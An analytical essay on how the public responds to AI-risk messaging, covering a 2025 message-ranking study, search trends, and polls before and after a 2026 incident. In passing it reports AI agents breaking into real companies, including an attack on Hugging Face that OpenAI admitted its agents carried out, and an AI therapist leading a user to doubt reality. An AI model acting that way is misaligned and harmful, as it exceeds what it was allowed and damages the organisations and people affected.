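A study in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people act, for instance by signing a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs came first, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth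 among people aged 18 to 24.

Google search data are consistent with this. Searches for "AI extinction" rose when the CAIS statement came out in May 2023, but from a very low level. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide" after news reports about the death of a 16-year-old.

This is useful evidence about what to put on a leaflet, but it doesn't show that extinction warnings fail. When people have to rank six themes, one must come last, even if all six would persuade them. Nobody in the test signed anything. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been neutral. A better-written message about extinction might have done better too.

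One of Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples also weakens their claim that people avoid thinking about death. They cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in moving public opinion. They explain that the war was easy to imagine because people remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is a good explanation, but it suggests that people can face a message about mass death if it seems real to them.

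On average, Hoes and Gilardi's readers became slightly more inclined to believe the warnings. Both findings can be true, because a person may accept that AI could be catastrophic and still care more about keeping a job.

A campaign about jobs has the advantage of hardly ever running into "just unplug it", because people don't expect to save accounting jobs by switching off a data centre. But someone who joins such a campaign could go on believing that AI can't be a security threat. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that this won't matter, because laws prompted by everyday harms, such as requirements for testing and independent audits, would also guard against catastrophes. They admit that politicians might stop at something like age limits for chatbots.

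Their paper also came out before the summer of 2026. They described losing control of AI as abstract and unprecedented, but it is less so now that AI agents have broken into real companies.

### Did opinion move after July 2026?

The polls that asked the same question more than once show little sign that the attack on Hugging Face changed people's minds. It should have changed some if concrete events persuade people better than arguments.

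The Quinnipiac University Poll has asked three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, months before the attack. In late September, after the attack, it was 53%, which Quinnipiac calls "little changed".

Reuters/Ipsos polls found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society in September 2026, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first used in March, according to The Straits Times. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, and the difference between them has a margin of about four, so the rise could be chance. Both polls were also taken after OpenAI had admitted that its agents were responsible, so they don't compare opinion before and after the news.

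Neither question is well suited to detecting a change of mind about loss of control. A break-in at a company most people had never heard of needn't affect anyone's day-to-day life, so a person could become much more afraid of runaway agents and still give Quinnipiac the same answer. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be better, but it has no earlier result to compare with. In March, 80% were concerned about AI in general, and in September 73% were concerned about human survival, but these figures don't show that concern fell, because the questions are different.

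*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) describes a survey, carried out before and after chatbots became popular, about who should make decisions in cases such as medical diagnosis, hiring and the release of prisoners. In the second round, far fewer people wanted AI to decide with a person only standing by to intervene, except in hiring, where the share rose slightly. So as AI became more familiar, people seem to have become less satisfied with just the power to step in, which is all an off switch provides.

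Even a large shift in opinion in the autumn of 2026 would have had many possible causes. The break-ins, the resignation at Anthropic and the AI companies' calls for a slowdown all came between the spring and late September. Politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon demanded federal action. People living near data centres were complaining about the noise, and an election was approaching. Someone who told a pollster in September that AI was bad for society might have been thinking about Hugging Face or about their electricity bill.

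Pollsters could narrow this down by questioning the same people repeatedly and asking those who changed their answers why. Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't would be less informative, because people already worried about AI probably read more about it.
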